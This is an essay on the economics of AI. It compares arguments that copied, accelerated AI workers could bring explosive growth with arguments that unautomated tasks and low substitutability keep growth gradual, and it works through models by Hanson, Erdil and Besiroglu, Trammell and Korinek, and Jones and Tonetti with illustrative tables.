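# Copied and Accelerated AI Workers: A New Industrial Revolution or a Transition Limited by Bottlenecks

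## What is being asked, and the growth economics it needs

Economic growth is the yearly rise in an economy's output, usually measured as gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the goods and services it produces. Growth in output per person in the United States has held at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, according to Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). The pace has changed a great deal over longer periods. British output per person grew by about 0.07 percent a year in the four centuries up to 1652 and by about 1 percent a year after 1850 (Clancy, 2026, *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*). The spread of farming probably brought an earlier, similar jump.

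AI raises the question of whether this could happen again. An AI system that can do a person's job can be run in as many copies as its owner has computers for, and each copy may work faster than the person did. Some economists and forecasters expect this to shift the growth rate as farming and industry did. Others expect growth to climb slowly, because whenever AI makes one thing plentiful, output comes to depend on something else that is still scarce. The two camps have argued for years without much movement, and Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes them as far apart even when they have incentives to find common ground.

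### Levels, rates and acceleration

"AI will raise growth" can mean at least three things, and a lot of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Suppose an economy is growing by 2 percent a year, and AI then raises its productivity by 20 percent, once, over the course of a decade. Growth rises to about 3.9 percent during that decade and then returns to 2 percent. Economists call this a level effect because output stays 20 percent above its old path but grows no faster than before. A growth effect is a lasting change in the growth rate itself, such as from 2 percent to 4 percent. After ten years, that growth effect would put output 21 percent above its old path, so economists could not tell from a decade of strong growth alone which effect had occurred. After fifty years, output would be 2.6 times its old path with the growth effect, but still only 20 percent above it with the level effect.

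The growth rate can also keep rising. Clancy (2026), in *What if we could automate invention?*, illustrates this with a staircase. Each step is a tenfold increase in the energy a civilisation uses and takes twice as much inventing as the one before. If people do the inventing and their number doubles each century, they climb one step per century indefinitely. If robots do it, and each step lets the economy build ten times as many robots, then each new step has ten times the inventors for twice the work, so it takes a fifth as long as the last. The steps take 100 years, then 20, then 4, then less than one, and infinitely many steps would take 125 years in total.

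In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a guide written partly for non-economists, Trammell and Korinek (2020) distinguish growth rates that rise without bound but stay finite at any date from a mathematical singularity, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. Nobody expects a literal singularity. Physics presumably rules it out, along with endless exponential growth. The important question is whether an economy might follow such a path for some time, until land, energy or some other limit began to constrain it.

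Growth rates are also hard to judge by intuition. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend first asking how much richer people will be in, say, 15 years, and then working out the implied growth rate. Doubling incomes over that period requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold rise requires 16.6 percent.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
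|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | 2,600 times |

A slow start means growth must be faster later. If growth stays at 2 percent a year for the first five years, doubling by year 15 requires about 6.1 percent a year for the remaining ten.

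Compared against the table, the forecasts that Moll and Imas collect differ more than they first appear to. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30 percent or more. Moll and Imas consider 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and call even that massive.

"Explosive growth" refers to the upper end of this range, but definitions vary. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines it as world output reaching 30 percent above its previous peak within a year. In a debate from the same year, *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu define it as growth at ten times the average rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. For output per person, that is about 20 percent a year, which would fit about 90 years of ordinary progress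 into ten years.

### Why saving and investing have not been enough

The robots on Clancy's staircase matter because the economy can build more of them as it grows. An input is accumulable if people can increase it by setting aside part of what they produce. A bakery can buy a second oven out of its earnings. It can also hire a second baker, but that person was already either working elsewhere or not working, and saving more does not add people to the population. Population depends on births and migration, and Clancy points out that family size in modern economies does not seem to respond much to the size of the economy.

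An economy that keeps adding one input while the other stays fixed runs into diminishing returns, just as ten bakers gain much less from a twentieth oven than from a second. In the textbook case, capital (machines and buildings) earns a third of all income and workers earn the rest. Doubling the capital with the same workforce then raises output by 26 percent, and raising it another 26 percent requires doubling the capital again. More capital also wears out each year as the stock grows, until replacing it uses up all of the economy's saving and the stock stops growing. This is why Trammell and Korinek conclude that capital accumulation cannot have been the main force behind long-run growth. That growth has had to come mainly from better technology, which lets each worker do what several did before.

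If machines could do everything that workers do, doubling the machines would double all the inputs to production, and the diminishing returns would disappear. In the simplest version, which Trammell and Korinek (2023) give in their rewritten *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, the key quantity is how many machines a machine can build in a year. If a machine can build half a machine a year and the economy saves a fifth of its output, the stock of machines grows by 10 percent a year before wear. This is a growth effect, because the stock keeps growing at that rate without any new inventions. If engineers also keep improving the machines, so that each one builds more than the last, the growth rate keeps rising.

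### Tasks and substitution

Most of the argument is about machines between a tractor and one that can do everything. Economists usually describe these machines with a task model, and much of the later work builds on the version in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019). In this model, output comes from many tasks. People do each task until someone finds a way to automate it, and then a machine does it wherever the machine is cheaper.

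An example adapted from one Clancy gives in the debate with Besiroglu shows how bottlenecks limit growth. A hundred workers are split evenly across ten tasks, and the final product needs all ten tasks in equal amounts. Engineers automate five of the tasks, and the fifty displaced workers retrain and join the others. Each remaining task now has twenty workers instead of ten, so output doubles. Installing a thousand more machines would not raise output further, because it still depends on what twenty people can do at each of the five human tasks. Automating half the tasks therefore has a level effect, meaning a one-time rise in output rather than a lasting increase in its growth rate.

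The example is extreme in assuming that machine work cannot make up for human work at all. The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how far one can replace the other. If the price of one input falls by 1 percent relative to another, buyers increase their relative use of it by σ percent. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because nobody buys extra left shoes however cheap they become. Trammell and Korinek give food and other goods as a pair with low substitutability, meaning an elasticity below 1. When food was much scarcer, people had to spend a larger share of their income on it, and that share shrank as food became plentiful. Factory-made and handmade goods have an elasticity above 1. As factory goods became plentiful, people switched to them so heavily that the share of income spent on them rose.

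Whether σ is above or below 1 makes an enormous difference once one input becomes abundant. Let an economy start with one unit of machine work M and one of human work H, equally weighted, and one unit of output. The standard formula is

Y = (½M^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

If human work stays fixed and machine work increases a hundredfold, output rises to 1.98 when σ is 0.5, and adding more machines can never bring it to 2. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes a simple product of the two inputs, and output reaches 10. When σ is 2, output rises to about 30 and has no upper limit. The scarce input therefore limits output whenever σ is below 1, while the plentiful input can drive growth alone if σ is above 1.

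According to Trammell and Korinek, estimates for today's economies put σ between labour and capital at no more than 1. They see the central question as whether and when AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth by itself. The answer may depend on more than this σ, because an economy in which σ between tasks stays below 1 can still escape the ceiling if machines learn to do every task, leaving no scarce human input.

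### Ideas that everyone can use at once

Production also depends on ideas, which, unlike machines or workers, any number of people can use at once. A building has less room for each person as more people use it, but the chain rule in calculus and the programming language Python, Besiroglu's examples in *The Great Inflection?*, are not used up. Economists call such things nonrival, and they lead to increasing returns. If an economy doubles its workers and its machines, it can run a second copy of everything it already does, which doubles output. It also has twice as many researchers, and all the workers can use their discoveries, so in time output more than doubles.

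Two things have limited this loop so far: new ideas appear to get harder to find, and the number of people looking for them cannot grow faster than the population for long.

Research also consists of tasks, some of which can be automated. Aghion and colleagues consider a one-time, permanent increase in the automated share of research tasks. With σ below 1, this in the usual case raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, because human researchers remain the scarce input. With σ equal to 1, long-run growth is permanently higher. With σ above 1, growth explodes under fairly general conditions, and would do so even without the extra automation. The outcome therefore depends on σ, which nobody has measured for AI systems doing research at scale.

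### What distinguishes an AI worker

Each human worker takes about twenty years to raise and educate. An ordinary machine such as a loom is quicker to make, but a second loom needs as much material as the first and can still only weave. An AI worker differs because a developer trains the system once, at great expense, and can then run as many copies as the available computing power, or compute, allows. Running a trained system is called inference, and it adds a cost for every copy and every task. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* (2025) reports that developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of GPUs, the specialised chips used for AI, while each running instance needs only a few dozen. On those figures, the chips that trained a system could afterwards run hundreds or thousands of copies.

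An AI worker combines nonrival knowledge with rival hardware. What the system learned in training is nonrival because a thousand copies can use it as easily as one. The chips it runs on are rival because a chip that is busy with one job is not available for another.

An operator can also change how fast an AI worker thinks, whereas a person's pace is roughly fixed. Within the limits of the hardware, the operator can give a copy more computing power so that it finishes sooner, or spread the same chips over more copies that run more slowly.

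AI labour can therefore be accumulated in a way that human labour cannot. In a small model by Erdil and Besiroglu, part of each year's saving goes on AI workers at a given price each, as it does on machinery, and the workforce grows with the economy. Price may limit this process, because a copy that costs more to run than the wage of the person it would replace will not replace anyone, however capable it is.

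Three positions follow from different views of which of these conditions will hold. Erdil and Besiroglu, following an argument that goes back to the economist Robin Hanson, argue that AI able to substitute broadly for human labour could plausibly speed up growth about tenfold. Jones, in his own work and in Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future AI*, argues that growth may well accelerate but only gradually, because essential tasks that people still have to do act as weak links. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, argues that machines will eventually do all the work that growth depends on, and that output will then grow at the same rate as the supply of compute.

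## The case that copied workers start a new era of growth

Anyone who expects machines to multiply economic growth has to explain why two centuries of machines taking over human jobs have not already done so. For most of that time, wages have risen. Hanson (2001), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, argues that different jobs complement each other, so a machine that does one job better raises the value of the rest. Within any single job, however, machines and people are substitutes, and the cheaper one gets the work. As long as machines do few jobs, the first effect dominates and wages rise with the economy. Once machines do most jobs, the second effect can dominate and wages can fall.

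Hanson pictured this as a landscape in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). Each task is a piece of land, and its height is people's advantage over machines at that task. Gourmet cooking is on high ground. The ocean covers the tasks that machines do better, and it rises as machines get cheaper or smarter. When factory machines took over most car assembly, saddle makers and stable hands lost income, but machinists and car designers gained because many more cars depended on their work.

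How suddenly the economy changes depends on how much jobs differ in the price at which machines become worth using. If those prices are spread evenly, each fall in the price of machines automates another small share of jobs, much as it has since the first factories. Hanson's scenario requires a great many jobs to have nearly the same threshold, so that a small further fall in price automates all of them. He expected this because he expected the first human-level machines to be whole-brain emulations, or computer models of particular scanned brains. An emulation would have roughly the same balance of abilities as the person it came from, so once it was worth running for one job, it would be worth running for most.

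AI has developed differently. Developers train today's systems on data, and Trammell and Korinek observe that these systems match or beat people mainly where public data is plentiful or where developers can generate it, as in coding and strategy games. This process doesn't guarantee a human balance of strengths, so AI's abilities may be much more uneven across tasks than Hanson supposed. This weakens his argument for a sudden transition more than his argument about where the transition ends.

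He gives three reasons why growth would speed up once machines can do most jobs. Firms could build machine workers in far less time than it takes to raise and educate a person, which he thought could by itself double or quadruple growth rates. The cost of computing has long fallen much faster than the economy has grown, and if most workers are computers, the cost of a worker would fall just as fast. A faster-growing economy would also use more computers and put more effort into improving them, so their cost would fall even faster. Machines would only need to be as competent as ordinary workers, provided they were cheap to copy, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, far more than the share of any other single input.

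### The 2001 model

We can use Hanson's model to check how much each reason matters. In the model, output depends on labour, ordinary computers, other capital and the general level of technology. Machine workers add to the number of human workers, while ordinary computers only help workers. Output rises by 0.25 percent for a 1 percent increase in labour, 0.5 percent for the same increase in other capital and 0.02 percent for the same increase in ordinary computers. Increasing all three by 1 percent therefore raises output by 0.77 percent, and doubling them raises it by only about 70 percent. The model assumes that the human population grows by 1.5 percent a year, technology improves by 1 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7 percent a year. It also assumes that nothing wears out and that new machines are ready at once.

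The steady growth rate is then a fraction. The numerator adds up the sources of growth, and the denominator shrinks as more of the inputs can be bought, because a richer economy then buys more of them.

Before machine workers: (1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3 percent a year

With machine workers: (1 + 0.27 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45 percent a year

The economy's doubling time drops from 16 years to 18 months. Almost all of this acceleration comes from Hanson's second reason. If computer prices did not fall, the first line would give growth of 2.9 percent and the second 4.3 percent, so building workers on demand would raise growth by about half. The tenfold jump requires the price of workers to keep falling fast, though not quite as fast as Hanson assumed. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving time of about two and a half years for the cost of computing hardware, and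 with that figure the formula still gives growth of 37 percent.

Some of Hanson's variations barely change the result. If people insist on human service in some jobs, and the exponent for human labour falls to 0.05 instead of zero, the doubling time is 27 months. But when he lets technology improve with experience instead of at a fixed rate, lowering the human exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, steady growth is no longer possible and the growth rate rises without limit. A model this sensitive is of little use for forecasting, and Hanson keeps to the more conservative version.

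He also replaces the plateau with a slope, supposing that people's advantage over computers is three times as large in the job three-quarters of the way up as in the job a quarter of the way up. Machines could then go from doing 25 percent of job types to 75 percent in four years. But the example also assumes that output per person grows by 22 percent a year during that time, so it illustrates a fast transition without giving much independent reason to expect one.

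Human wages in these models rise for a long time and then fall nearly as fast as computer prices. People could still become much richer if they kept a steady share of the capital.

### What an employer can do with copies

In the 2001 model, a machine worker is just a worker whose price falls over time. Copying also lets employers do things they could not do with people, however low their wages.

Firms that can copy AI workers would train a few machines intensively and copy the best ones. Hanson guessed in IEEE Spectrum that the first human-level machine might cost many billions of dollars, its first copy millions and its millionth copy thousands or less. Suppose a firm trains a hundred candidates at $1 million each and runs 100,000 copies of the best one. Training all the candidates adds $1,000 to the cost of each copy, and the firm can fill every post with the best candidate. A hospital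 that finds the best surgeon in a hundred can fill only one post with that surgeon. As Erdil and Besiroglu point out, an employer of people has to draw from a wide distribution of intelligence, conscientiousness and communication skills.

Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, whose estimates Trammell and Korinek report, argue that the average ability of researchers has declined as a larger share of the population has gone into research. The standard estimate is that increasing the number of researchers by 1 percent a year sustains technological progress of about a third of a percent a year. Ekerdt and Wu estimate about three-fifths of a percent when ability is held constant. Copies of one excellent researcher would not lower average ability, so on these figures increasing their number would yield nearly twice as much progress as the standard estimate implies.

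But the best worker at one job may be mediocre at another. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated a freelance market in which a single agent could take on many jobs at once. The agents with the best reputations took a disproportionate share of the work. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for an equal division to 1 when one party takes everything, was 0.70 when all jobs needed the same skill and 0.24 when there were 64 different skills. The hundred agents in this test acted at random, so the result follows from how reputation and capacity work in the simulation and is weak evidence of how real AI systems would compete. Still, it suggests that a varied economy would need many different best workers, each with its own training cost and fewer copies to spread it over.

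Copies can also be temporary. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagines simulated people who copy themselves hundreds of times to try different approaches to a problem. They would then keep and multiply the version that succeeded. The same economics apply to any worker that runs as software. A firm could take on 500 staff for one afternoon, all of whom already knew its business, and pay only for the computing they used.

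Running a copy faster can shorten tasks that adding more copies cannot. Ten copies can review ten contracts at once, but they cannot finish a negotiation in a tenth of the time, because each offer depends on the reply to the last one. A copy that thinks ten times as fast can, provided the other side keeps up. Karnofsky adds that a manager could speed up one team and slow down another so that every part of a project was ready on the same day, and could run idle workers very slowly to save money.

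Most of these advantages, including better selection and scheduling, raise the level of output without permanently raising its growth rate. A lasting change in the growth rate requires a process whose results feed back into it.

### The loop that births used to close

In *The Duplicator* (2021), Karnofsky imagines a machine, borrowed from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, that turns one person into two identical adults. In a standard account of long-run growth, people have ideas, ideas raise output, and more output supports more people, who have more ideas. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Since then, extra output has made people richer rather than more numerous, and the growth rate has been roughly constant. A duplicator would restore the loop, because making another worker would take only resources. Karnofsky acknowledges that economists dispute how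 well this account fits the distant past.

His numerical example starts with 100 people who produce 100 units of output. Every ten units is enough to make one more duplicate, and they have five ideas a year, which together raise productivity by 5 percent. The table continues the example on the assumption that ideas stay in proportion to the number of people. In the last row, the effort needed for each idea rises with the cube of productivity, which roughly matches the standard estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find.

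| | Growth in year 1 | Year 10 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas, but no copies | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Copies, but no new ideas | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Copies and ideas | 16% | 38% | 146% |
| Copies, with ideas getting harder | 16% | 20% | 24% |

Copying alone produces steady growth, and new ideas make that growth accelerate. If ideas get harder to find, growth accelerates much more slowly but keeps accelerating throughout these fifteen years, because each idea also makes the next copy easier to afford.

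However, the starting rate of 10 percent in the second row is an assumption. It combines how much a copy costs with how much of their output people are willing to spend on copying, and the case for a new era depends heavily on both.

### Growth when saving can buy workers

In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) describe artificial labour as something that works like labour in production and accumulates like capital. If it can do every job, the growth rate can be derived in a few steps.

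Let K be the value of everything the economy produces with, including buildings, machinery and the computers that run AI workers. With no scarce human input, output is proportional to this stock, so Y = vK, where v is the yearly output from each dollar of stock. People save a share s of output and invest it, which adds svK to the stock each year. Wear removes a fraction d of the stock. The growth rate g of the stock, and therefore of output, is

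g = sv − d.

Even with full automation, growth could stay close to today's rate. If people save 20 percent of output, each dollar of stock produces 40 cents a year and 5 percent of the stock wears out each year, growth is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent. If people save 60 percent, growth is 19 percent, but a saving rate that high would be extraordinary. Erdil and Besiroglu cite East Asian economies as examples of saving 40 percent.

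Changing v matters more because v has no such ceiling. The inverse of v is the time a machine takes to produce output worth its price.

| Yearly output per dollar of stock | Time to repay its cost | Growth, saving 20% | Growth, saving 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 4 years | 0% | 10% |
| $0.40 | 2.5 years | 3% | 19% |
| $1.00 | 1 year | 15% | 55% |
| $1.75 | 7 months | 30% | 100% |
| $4.00 | 3 months | 75% | 235% |

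For the economy to grow 30 percent a year at an ordinary saving rate, machine workers and everything they work with must repay their cost in about seven months. They would not have to repay it that quickly from the start. If engineers raised v by 10 percent a year from 0.4, growth would climb from 3 percent to 16 percent after ten years and to 28 percent after fifteen.

For comparison, Erdil and Besiroglu put American output in 2019 at about $20 trillion and the capital stock at about $70 trillion, so v was about 0.29. They still get 30 percent growth with a 20 percent saving rate and no technological progress, by assuming that an AI worker as productive as the average American costs about $15,000. They derive that figure from chip prices and an estimate of how much computing the human brain does.

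Their equations imply that, in the mix of investments that grows fastest, each AI worker has only about $6,400 of other capital and produces about $32,000 a year. The average American worker in 2019 had about $390,000 of capital and produced about $110,000. The explosive growth comes from vast numbers of very cheap workers, each with less than 2 percent of the capital an American worker has. This is possible because their production function sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at exactly 1, the upper end of what Trammell and Korinek consider realistic for today's economies. If each AI worker instead needed as much other capital as an American worker does, v could not exceed 0.29 even if the copies were free, and growth would stay below 1 percent at a 20 percent saving rate.

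Reality probably lies between these extremes. A copy needs little besides its chips to write software, but it needs an entire plant to make steel. For copied workers to start a new era of growth, they must therefore be cheap and also either produce a lot with little equipment or find ways to make the equipment much cheaper.

Delays in investment would also slow growth. In Erdil and Besiroglu's appendix, a delay of about three years reduces growth to roughly 60 percent of what it would otherwise be, which would turn 30 percent growth into about 19 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu describe their result as robust to slow investment, and 19 percent would still be far faster than any large economy has grown for long, but it falls short of their own threshold for explosive growth.

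The saving rate may also change. Edhan and Hellman ask when saving from machine income alone can pay for further automation, a point they call breakaway. Until then, automation depends partly on the savings of workers whose wages it may be eroding, but after breakaway falling wages no longer threaten the supply of investment. Suppose wages are 60 percent of income and workers save a tenth of them, while owners of capital save 35 percent of the rest. The economy then saves 20 percent of its income. If all income went to owners and they still saved 35 percent of it, growth with v at 0.4 would rise from 3 percent to 9 percent without any improvement in the machines.

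Trammell and Korinek review models that reach different conclusions on this, since retired owners might spend most of what they receive. They also show that if machines keep getting better at making machines, people with ordinary preferences would not cut their saving fast enough to stop growth from accelerating.

### Production and research

Trammell and Korinek, whose review appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth in nearly all the models they consider. In one example, land and other natural resources cannot be expanded and earn a steady 5 percent of income, which is more than they earn now. Growth then cannot accelerate for ever, but it settles at about twenty times the rate of technological progress, compared with about one and a half times today. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, that is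 20 percent growth instead of 1.5 percent. The same logic applies to Hanson's model, but the exponents on the inputs that money can buy add up to only 0.77, against 0.95 in Trammell and Korinek's example. This is why copying did so little in his model without falling computer prices.

Automating only research has a less certain effect. People would still be needed to produce goods, and discoveries get harder to make. On the standard estimate, the long-run rate of technological progress would rise from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, technology would advance by 0.5 percent a year instead of 0.33. Progress could surge temporarily first, as investment went into automated laboratories, and the long-run gain could be far larger if machine research scales better than human research. Automating research might also lead to production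 being automated sooner.

Automating both production and research makes it easier for growth to accelerate. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that even if doubling all the machines and AI workers raised output by only 60 percent, improving technology would make up the difference and growth would still speed up. This is probably the strongest part of the case, because it holds even when new ideas are hard to find and land or energy is fairly scarce.

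Not all the models require someone to invent a machine that can do everything. Trammell and Korinek point out that if such a machine is possible at any fixed price, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), accumulating data and capital keeps widening the range of automated tasks, and growth becomes explosive even if capital and labour are complements at any given level of automation. However, the model treats all tasks as alike, which leaves out the possibility that the last few are much harder to automate than the rest.

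### Whether copies can do nearly all the work

Erdil and Besiroglu assess nine objections to explosive growth. They consider five unlikely to block it, meaning a 10 to 33 percent chance each: regulation, scarce inputs such as land, slow automation, trouble getting AI systems to behave as intended, and faulty statistics. They give the other four, including physical limits and a preference for human-made goods, a 1 to 10 percent chance each. If the nine were independent, the chance that none of them blocks explosive growth would be between 9 and 57 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that they are correlated, since very capable AI would help to get around several at once, and judge explosive growth "about as likely as not" by the end of the century. They call estimates below 20 percent unreasonably low but also consider high confidence unwarranted, because the growth models are being applied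 far outside the conditions in which they have been tested.

Those odds are based on the assumption that AI can do most or all of the tasks in the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu also work out what happens if it cannot. In the table, people keep a fixed share of tasks, machine work on all the others becomes unlimited, and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is one third, which they consider pessimistic.

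| Tasks left to people | Total rise in output | Yearly growth if spread over 10 years | If spread over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89-fold | 57% | 16% |
| 10% | 32-fold | 41% | 12% |
| 25% | 8-fold | 23% | 7% |

Even if people still do a quarter of tasks, the gain in output is enormous by historical standards. But it is a one-time rise in the level of output, and growth afterwards depends on how fast people improve at the tasks they still do. Copies that do most of the work could therefore produce a few decades of very fast growth, but a lasting new era of growth requires them to do practically all of the work or to keep taking over the remaining tasks.

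A less demanding version of the premise is enough for the stock of machines to grow by itself. Copies only need to do all the work of making more machines, including mining, power generation, chip manufacture and construction. Karnofsky argues that digital people could do everything needed to make more computers even if they were poor substitutes for people elsewhere. Trammell and Korinek confirm that this is coherent. In their version, machines multiply rapidly while consumer goods still need human workers. If machines cannot easily replace those workers, people's consumption grows no faster than human productivity allows. Industry would then double every few years while living standards rose slowly.

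Either version needs machines that can work in the physical world. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the main remaining barriers to capable robots are control and cost. Control depends largely on better AI. Trammell and Korinek estimate that AI systems still need about ten thousand times more data than people to learn comparable skills, and that the gap could close in one to two decades if recent progress continues. They add that new kinds of jobs would not protect human work for long after that, because a machine with all the underlying human abilities could do those jobs too.

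The cost of robots is harder to dismiss. Erdil and Besiroglu's price of $15,000 per AI worker covers only computing, not a robot body. They mention that industrial robots cost around $100,000 each, though mass production could make them much cheaper. If every AI worker needed a $100,000 robot, their formula would give growth of about 7 percent a year before wear, instead of 30.

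## The case that unautomated tasks keep growth gradual

If copied workers can do nearly all tasks but not every one, the tasks left to people may determine how fast the economy grows. Economists worked out much of this reasoning long before they applied it to AI.

### Cost disease and O-rings

William Baumol described the basic problem in 1967. Suppose 100 workers make radios and provide nursing care, and people want equal amounts of both. Each worker can produce one unit of either, so 50 do each job and the economy produces 50 units of each. Engineers then make the radio workers ten times as productive. The factories now need only about nine people, the rest become nurses, and output of each rises to 91. A second tenfold improvement raises output by another 9 percent, and a third by less than 1 percent. By then nearly everyone is a nurse, and a unit of nursing costs as much as a thousand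 radios, although nurses work as they did at the start.

As an economy gets better at making one thing, that thing matters less for further growth, an effect economists call cost disease. Farming's share of GDP, and more recently manufacturing's, has often shrunk as the sector became more productive, while many services that improved more slowly have taken a larger share.

Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory leads to a similar conclusion but starts from the quality of work. It is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* applies the theory to jobs in which every task has to succeed for the result to be acceptable. If a job has twenty steps and a worker gets each one right 95 percent of the time, the whole job succeeds only 36 percent of the time. A machine that does seventeen of the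 steps perfectly raises this to 86 percent, and any further improvement has to come from the other three.

The theory also explains why partial automation can make workers more valuable. If all twenty steps each succeed 95 percent of the time, perfecting one of them raises the success rate of the whole job by about 2 percentage points. If a machine already does the other nineteen perfectly, perfecting the last one raises the rate by 5 points. Jones gives radiologists as an example. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, yet there are more radiologists today and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job. Uber drivers are in a weaker position because AI may do their whole job.

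Links between tasks can sometimes make change abrupt. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) presents a model in which automating one step of a job is worthwhile if AI can also do the neighbouring steps, so that it handles a whole run of them. A firm may therefore gain very little from better AI for years and then gain a lot at once. The economy could still change gradually if firms reached that point at different times.

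Aghion and colleagues brought cost disease into the task model. They found that the tasks left to people could hold growth back for a long time, and that growth could explode if AI took over all tasks in production and research. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu (2024) then let machines improve at different rates on different tasks. Improving machines lowers capital's share of income because the tasks they do become cheaper, while automating more tasks raises it. If these effects roughly cancel, an economy can automate for decades with steady growth and a stable labour share, much as the United States has done.

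These models describe what could happen but don't measure how much automation has contributed in practice. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to measure that contribution and then project the result forward. Charles Jones is a professor of economics at Stanford's Graduate School of Business, where Christopher Tonetti is an associate professor. Jones went on leave in 2026 to join The Anthropic Institute, a research arm of Anthropic, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named Federal Reserve task force*. Jones and Tonetti warn in version 0.4 of the paper, from March 2026, that its numbers may change, and slides that Jones presented in May already contain some newer ones.

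### What infinitely productive machines would add

Jones and Tonetti assume that output requires many tasks and that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1. Within a single task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper:

output of a task = (machine productivity × machines) + (human productivity × workers)

Total output Y then combines the output Yᵢ of every task, each with a weight αᵢ. Leaving out a term for productivity gains that affect all tasks alike, the formula is

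Y^((σ−1)/σ) = the sum over all tasks of αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ).

When σ is 0.5, the exponents equal −1 and the formula becomes 1/Y = the sum of αᵢ/Yᵢ. The tasks add up like the legs of a journey, where the total time is the sum of the times for each leg. If one leg takes a third of the total time, covering it instantly would make the journey only 1.5 times as fast.

The general result takes only a few steps. Let s be the share of the economy's spending that goes on some group of tasks, such as writing software. With competitive markets, s is also that group's share of the sum on the right-hand side of the formula. Now suppose machines become infinitely productive at those tasks. Because σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the group's part of the sum falls to zero. The rest of the sum is unchanged and equals 1 − s of the old total. Solving for Y gives

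new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. At σ = 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's preferred value, infinitely productive software would raise output by 0.9 percent. They also consider all cognitive work, which they define as anything a remote worker could do on a computer. Workers receive about two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one third. The formula then gives an output gain of about 19 percent, though they report 18.

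The table shows output after the change as a multiple of output before it.

| Share of the economy that becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (cognitive work) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The gain from software is small in every column. The gain from cognitive work ranges from one decent decade of growth to more than a tripling of output. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), written by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports that the published version gives a gain of 19 percent from replacing half of the economy's inputs. That figure matches the result for σ = 0.2.

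These gains are much smaller than Erdil and Besiroglu's 89-fold rise with 5 percent of tasks left to people. At the same σ of one third, this formula gives a rise of only about 4.5-fold, because it leaves out what displaced workers would produce if they moved to the remaining tasks. Moving them would put twenty times as many people on each of those tasks.

If the half of the workforce displaced from cognitive work moved to the other human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, then at σ = 0.3 output would rise by about 48 percent instead of 19. But retraining an accountant as an electrician takes years and may not go well, so the lower figure is probably closer to the truth at first and the higher one later.

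### How low σ is

The evidence that σ is below 1 is fairly good, but the evidence for 0.3 is much weaker. Jones and Tonetti cite Gechert and colleagues (2022), who reviewed earlier estimates and argue for an average of 0.3, but also Young (2025), who finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval (2021), who find 0.5 to 0.7.

These estimates all measure substitution between capital and labour, which should be easier than substitution between tasks. When wages rise, a firm can both use less of the tasks that people do and give some of those tasks to machines. The estimates include both responses, but σ includes only the first, so Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates as upper limits on σ.

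Other modellers choose higher values of σ from similar evidence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that models of AI-driven growth usually set σ between 0.5 and 0.67, based on estimates for capital and labour. With σ in that range, infinitely productive cognitive work would raise output by 50 to 128 percent, even if no displaced worker found other work.

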